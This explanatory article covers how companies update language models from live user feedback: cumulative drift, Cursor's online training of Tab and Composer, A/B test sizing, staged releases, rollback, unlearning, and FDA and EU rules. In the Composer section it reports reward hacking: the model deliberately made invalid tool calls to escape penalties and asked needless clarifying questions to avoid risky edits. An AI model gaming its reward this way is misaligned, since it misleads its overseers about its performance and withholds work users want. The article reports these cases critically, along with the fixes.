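Learning from follow-up messages can change a model for one user or for everyone. Kleine Buening and colleagues also used it to train shared models on 14,000 real conversations. An 8-billion-parameter model improved on all five of the main tests, while a 4-billion-parameter one improved on two and lost 1.2 percentage points on hard maths and coding problems. A message such as "cups, please" could be used in that kind of training as easily as in a personal update, and the shared model would then become more likely to use cups for everyone.

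Ratings of personalised answers can also mislead a company. Suppose a user's memory contains a note that they prefer measurements in cups, the assistant gives a recipe in cups, and the user presses thumbs up. If the company trains on the recipe and the rating without the note, the rating looks like evidence that people in general prefer cups. Including the note avoids this mistake, but it exposes personal information to training and may teach the model to follow notes too readily. Ratings of answers written without personal context would be safer for updating a model that all users share.

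Personal updates can also hide a problem with the shared model. Once users who want cups have them, they stop complaining, so the remaining ratings make grams look more popular than they are. The company could count how many users have saved the same preference, without reading the rest of their notes. If 60% of American users had asked for cups, the company would have a good reason to test cups as the default in the United States.

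Keeping everything on the user's device, as Kongsilp proposes for small models, would stop personal feedback from reaching the shared model. But the company would have no record if an adapter collapsed after a few thank-yous, and would have to rely on the device to test each new version of the adapter before using it.

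## How often to update, and how to undo an update

A company chooses both how far each update moves the model and how often to update. Limiting the size of each update isn't enough, because small changes can add up. At β = 2, a one-unit reward for using cups raises the share of recipes that use them from 5% to only 8% after one update. But if each new version becomes the reference model for the next update and the reward stays the same, the share reaches 89% after ten updates. No single update moves the model more than about 0.03 nats on recipe prompts, yet the tenth version is 2.3 nats from the original.

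Small side effects from updates can add up. If each update shifts a test score by 0.1 points up or down at random, 100 updates will typically shift it by about 1 point. If every shift is downward, the score falls by 10 points.

Frequent updates also leave less time to notice harm that appears slowly. If a fault takes a week to show up, a company on Cursor's five-hour schedule will have released more than 30 newer versions by then.

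### Why training needs fresh feedback

There is still a good technical reason to update often. Users can rate only the answers they receive, so ratings collected last month apply to the model as it was then. That data may include hundreds of ratings of a habit the model has since lost and none of a habit it has just developed. Engineers call data on-policy if it comes from the version of the model they are training, and off-policy if it comes from another.

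Engineers can partly correct for ratings collected on an older version of the model by reweighting them. If the old version gave an answer 1% of the time and the new one gives it 20% of the time, each rating of that answer has to count 20 times as much. A few ratings can then dominate the result, which lowers the effective sample size.

Cursor first used this kind of training on Tab, its autocomplete model, which suggests a programmer's next edit and handled over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that their training method correctly estimates how to adjust the weights only if the suggestions it learns from come from the current model. The team therefore had to release each new version to users before the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

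In a simplified form of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it scores an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which equals p − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when the user is more than 25% likely to accept it.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. For the same number of requests, accepted suggestions therefore rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). Nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer suggestions that people didn't want.

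### Cursor's coding model

In March 2026, Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, which can edit files and run commands. The Composer team, Jackson and colleagues, repeats this cycle:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current version, and the team turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
2. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
3. The team runs the new version on a collection of tests, including Cursor's own CursorBench, to check that it has not become significantly worse.
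4. If the results are good, the new version goes live.

The whole process takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. Even so, the team found that the rewards were noisy and that training needed large batches to make progress. They also expected older data to increase the risk of over-optimisation.

In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. These are modest gains, and Cursor did not publish the number of users, the starting rates or the margins of error. Delays also fell by 10.3%, so users may have complained less partly because they got faster answers.

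Composer also learned two ways to cheat during live training. One involved tool calls, which coding models often make, for example to read a file. The team originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a failure in that example never counted against Composer. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on purpose when it was likely to fail a task. The team fixed this by keeping those examples and treating them as bad ones.

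Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user to clarify the request instead of writing code. Some requests do need clarifying, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, and the editing rate would have fallen steeply if the team had not changed the reward. Tab also scored zero for doing nothing, which made sense because an unwanted suggestion is worse than none, but someone who asks Composer to change a program usually wants the change.

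### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating in live training than in a simulation. A model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and will object, which in effect turns each attempt to cheat into a "bug report".

This argument is only partly convincing because it assumes that the reward captures what users want, and in both of Composer's cases it did not. The team discovered the needless questions through monitoring, and users' objections did not correct the model on their own. Developers can also catch cheating in simulations, and Cursor's *Composer 2.5* reports reward hacking in the artificial tasks used to train a later model.

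Real users provide a useful check on faults they can see quickly. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. That feedback can reveal that a program won't run, but not that it has a security hole nobody finds for a month. Jackson and colleagues expect longer tasks to produce less frequent but clearer feedback, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. Less frequent feedback will make a five-hour cycle harder to sustain.

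### What a live test can detect

Before releasing an update to everyone, a company can run an A/B test and compare how often each version receives a thumbs-down. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = 16 × p(1 − p)/d²

answers. Here p is the average of the two thumbs-down rates and d is the difference between them. If 1% of answers normally receive a thumbs-down, the formula gives:

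| What the update does | Whose answers the company compares | Answers needed per version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raises the rate from 1.0% to 1.1% for everyone | All users | 166,000 |
| Doubles the rate for 2% of users | All users | 4 million |
| Doubles the rate for 2% of users | Only those users | 2,400 |

In the second row, the overall rate rises only from 1.00% to 1.02%, so the test needs 24 times as much data even though the harm to the affected users is much worse. In the third row, the company knows which users to look at. It would still have to collect about 120,000 answers per version to get 2,400 from that group, but this is far fewer than 4 million.

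Checking many groups separately creates false alarms. With 50 groups and a 5% significance level, two or three will look worse by chance. The company can use a stricter level of 0.1%, which slightly more than doubles the number of answers it needs from each group.

These figures assume that the answers are independent. If each user contributes 20 answers and the correlation between a user's answers is 0.05, the company needs almost twice as many answers.

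Time is often the tighter limit. Suppose an assistant gives 10 million answers a day, and 1% of them come from the new version. Because the old version supplies so much data, the new one needs only about half the number in the table. Detecting the rise to 1.02% would still take about 20 days, and updating every five hours would produce 96 newer versions in that time.

A company can more easily detect damage that builds up over several updates if it keeps a small random group of users on an old version for a few weeks. If ten updates each raise the thumbs-down rate by 0.02 points, the company is unlikely to notice the effect of any single one. Together they raise the rate from 1.0% to 1.2%, which the company can detect with about 44,000 answers per version. The group on the old version must be large enough to produce that many answers, and its members have to wait for any improvements.

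### Releasing in stages

A staged release starts with employees or volunteers, then moves to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. The company checks the results before each expansion. This limits how many people a bad update can reach, but a small stage may miss a rare fault. If a fault affects one conversation in 10,000, a trial with 10,000 conversations has only a 63% chance of including at least one case.

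RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a reproduction of the Tab method that follows a similar plan. New versions can go first to users who have opted in, and the results of an A/B test then determine whether to deploy them. The experiment had no real users. An AI judge scored code from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, slightly above that of a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The same judge appears to have provided both the training rewards and the final scores, so the gain may partly reflect the judge's biases.

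RLinf used no KL penalty and relied on PPO's clipping and a low learning rate to keep training stable, so nothing in the method limits how far the model can move from its starting point over months of training.

### Limiting total drift

To control cumulative drift, the company has to compare each new version with a fixed, approved version as well as with the previous release. Suppose a release passes if its test score is no more than half a point below the previous release's score. Twenty releases could then each pass and together lower the score by 10 points, which would take about four days at Cursor's pace. If the rule used the approved version's score instead, the score could fall by at most half a point in total, apart from measurement error.

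The company can apply the same idea during training. If the approved version remains the reference model for all ten updates at β = 2, the best model still gives cups 8% of the time rather than 89%. This also blocks large changes that users want, so the company should occasionally approve a new reference after a full review. With a small limit on total drift and regular reviews, the company can update often without the model changing much between reviews.

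A fixed set of test questions makes the versions comparable, but average scores can hide changes. Two versions that each get 900 out of 1,000 questions right might fail the same 100 questions or completely different ones. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) therefore suggest comparing individual answers as well as overall abilities. They also consider indicators that are easier to measure, such as the amount of data and computation in an update, but experiments would first need to show that these predict changes in behaviour. They do not propose a threshold, because they regard that as a policy choice.

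Test questions also lose value if the company keeps adjusting the model until it passes them. The company should hide some questions from the people who tune the training, and add new ones when users report faults. It can still use new questions to measure drift if it also runs them on the approved version.

### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback means replacing the current model with a saved earlier version. The company has to save the weights, the system prompt and any other software that affects the answers. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o, even though that version was already available.

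A rollback removes good changes along with bad ones. If a company discovers a fault that entered the model a week ago, restoring the version saved before then removes all the updates since, including repairs to other faults. The company can retrain from that version without the bad data, but it has to know which data were bad. Recording which version produced each rated answer makes this easier.

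Changing the weights back also doesn't undo what the model did while it was live. Programmers may have kept its faulty code, and the model's memory may contain notes based on its mistakes. The ratings users gave the faulty version are still in the company's logs. If the company trains on them again without fixing the reward, the fault may return.

### Why one user's influence is hard to delete

Suppose the company learns that one user sent dishonest ratings a month ago. It can delete the ratings from its database, but this doesn't change the model's weights. No separate part of the model contains that user's contribution, because each training step combines many people's feedback.

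Subtracting the original adjustment would not work either, because every later adjustment depended on the weights at the time and would have been different without that user. Other people's ratings would also have been different. If the dishonest ratings made the assistant use cups more often, other users then saw and rated more recipes in cups, so some of their honest ratings exist only because of the dishonest ones.

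The surest way to remove a user's influence is to return to the last version from before their first rating and repeat the training without their ratings. On a five-hour schedule, removing a month of influence would mean repeating about 144 updates. The result still wouldn't be exact, because the company can't find out how other users would have rated the answers the model would have given without that user's influence. If the company has removed the links between ratings and user IDs, it may not be able to find the dishonest ratings.

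Faster methods, known as machine unlearning, adjust the existing weights to remove the effect of particular data. Pacchiardi and colleagues warn that nobody can generally be sure in advance what most unlearning methods or further training will change. A company should therefore test an unlearned model as carefully as any other update. An influence cap helps because it leaves less to remove.

A personal adapter is much simpler to undo than a shared update, because the company can delete it. The company could make shared updates easier to undo by training a separate adapter on each group of users and combining the adapters' outputs. To remove one person's data, it would then need to retrain only the adapter for that person's group, though each adapter would learn from less feedback.

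### Medical devices in the United States

Some regulators let companies update a product repeatedly if they agree in advance on what may change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which the agency issued in final form in August 2025. It covers medical devices that include AI software, so an ordinary recipe assistant falls outside it. A plan has three parts:

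- a description of the planned changes
- the methods for developing, testing and releasing them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to sell the device. Changes that would normally require a new application do not need one if they follow an authorised plan. A law from December 2022 provides the legal basis for these plans, though the guidance is not binding.

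Under the FDA's 2024 version of the guidance, the manufacturer should propose a limited number of specific changes that it can test, and set the pass marks in advance. It should also say how often it expects to update the device, and whether changes will vary between hospitals or patients. Automatic updates are possible, but the FDA suggests limiting what they can change. If the manufacturer departs from the plan, it will probably need a new application.

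Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report that the FDA also says manufacturers should assess the impact of their planned changes both individually and together. Many devices reach the market after their makers show they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a change plan, the comparison must use the version from before any changes under the plan, unless the FDA has cleared the updated version in a new application. This stops a series of planned updates from gradually moving the standard for later devices.

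It is too early to judge these plans by their results with devices that learn continuously. When the 2024 guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the US market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not adapt over time.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has similar rules for high-risk AI systems, which include safety components of some regulated products and systems for listed purposes such as choosing job applicants. The provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements, before selling it and again after any substantial modification.

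The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and included it in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128* says that the provider must also have assessed the change at that time. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), learning from user feedback can qualify if the system stays within the limits of the original risk assessment. CERRE is a research centre, and several of its members, including Apple and Microsoft, supported or gave input to the series that the paper belongs to.

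The European Commission's *Article 15* also requires providers to reduce the risk that a system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs. For example, a hiring system might favour one group of applicants, then learn from the records of the people it helped to select. The same article calls for measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

These requirements do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, effective July 27, 2026, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amendment postponed the requirements to December 2, 2027 for systems with a listed purpose and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The article on conformity assessments was not postponed and has applied since August 2, 2026, but the main requirements that an assessment checks start on the later dates. Most high-risk systems on the market before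 those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design does not change.

Providers may find the exception for learning systems hard to use. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that can guarantee in advance how much a given amount of training will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. A provider can instead set limits and tests in advance, then reject any update that fails. The FDA's plans also work this way, but the approach depends on the quality of the tests.

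A permitted update can also cause harm outside the system that changed. CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates the risks of surgery and another uses those estimates to decide when to raise an alarm. An update that follows its plan exactly and makes the estimates more accurate could still make the alarms less reliable, because the alarm system was tested with the old estimates.

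General-purpose chatbots mostly fall outside these rules on modifications. CERRE points out that they generally have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no approved version to compare an update with. A company that turns one into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, which needs an assessment. The Act's treatment of live A/B tests of chatbots is less clear, because its exemption for research before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

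Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have separate duties, including evaluating their models and reporting serious incidents. But they do not need a new conformity assessment each time users' ratings change a chatbot, so the company largely decides how far the chatbot may drift between reviews.
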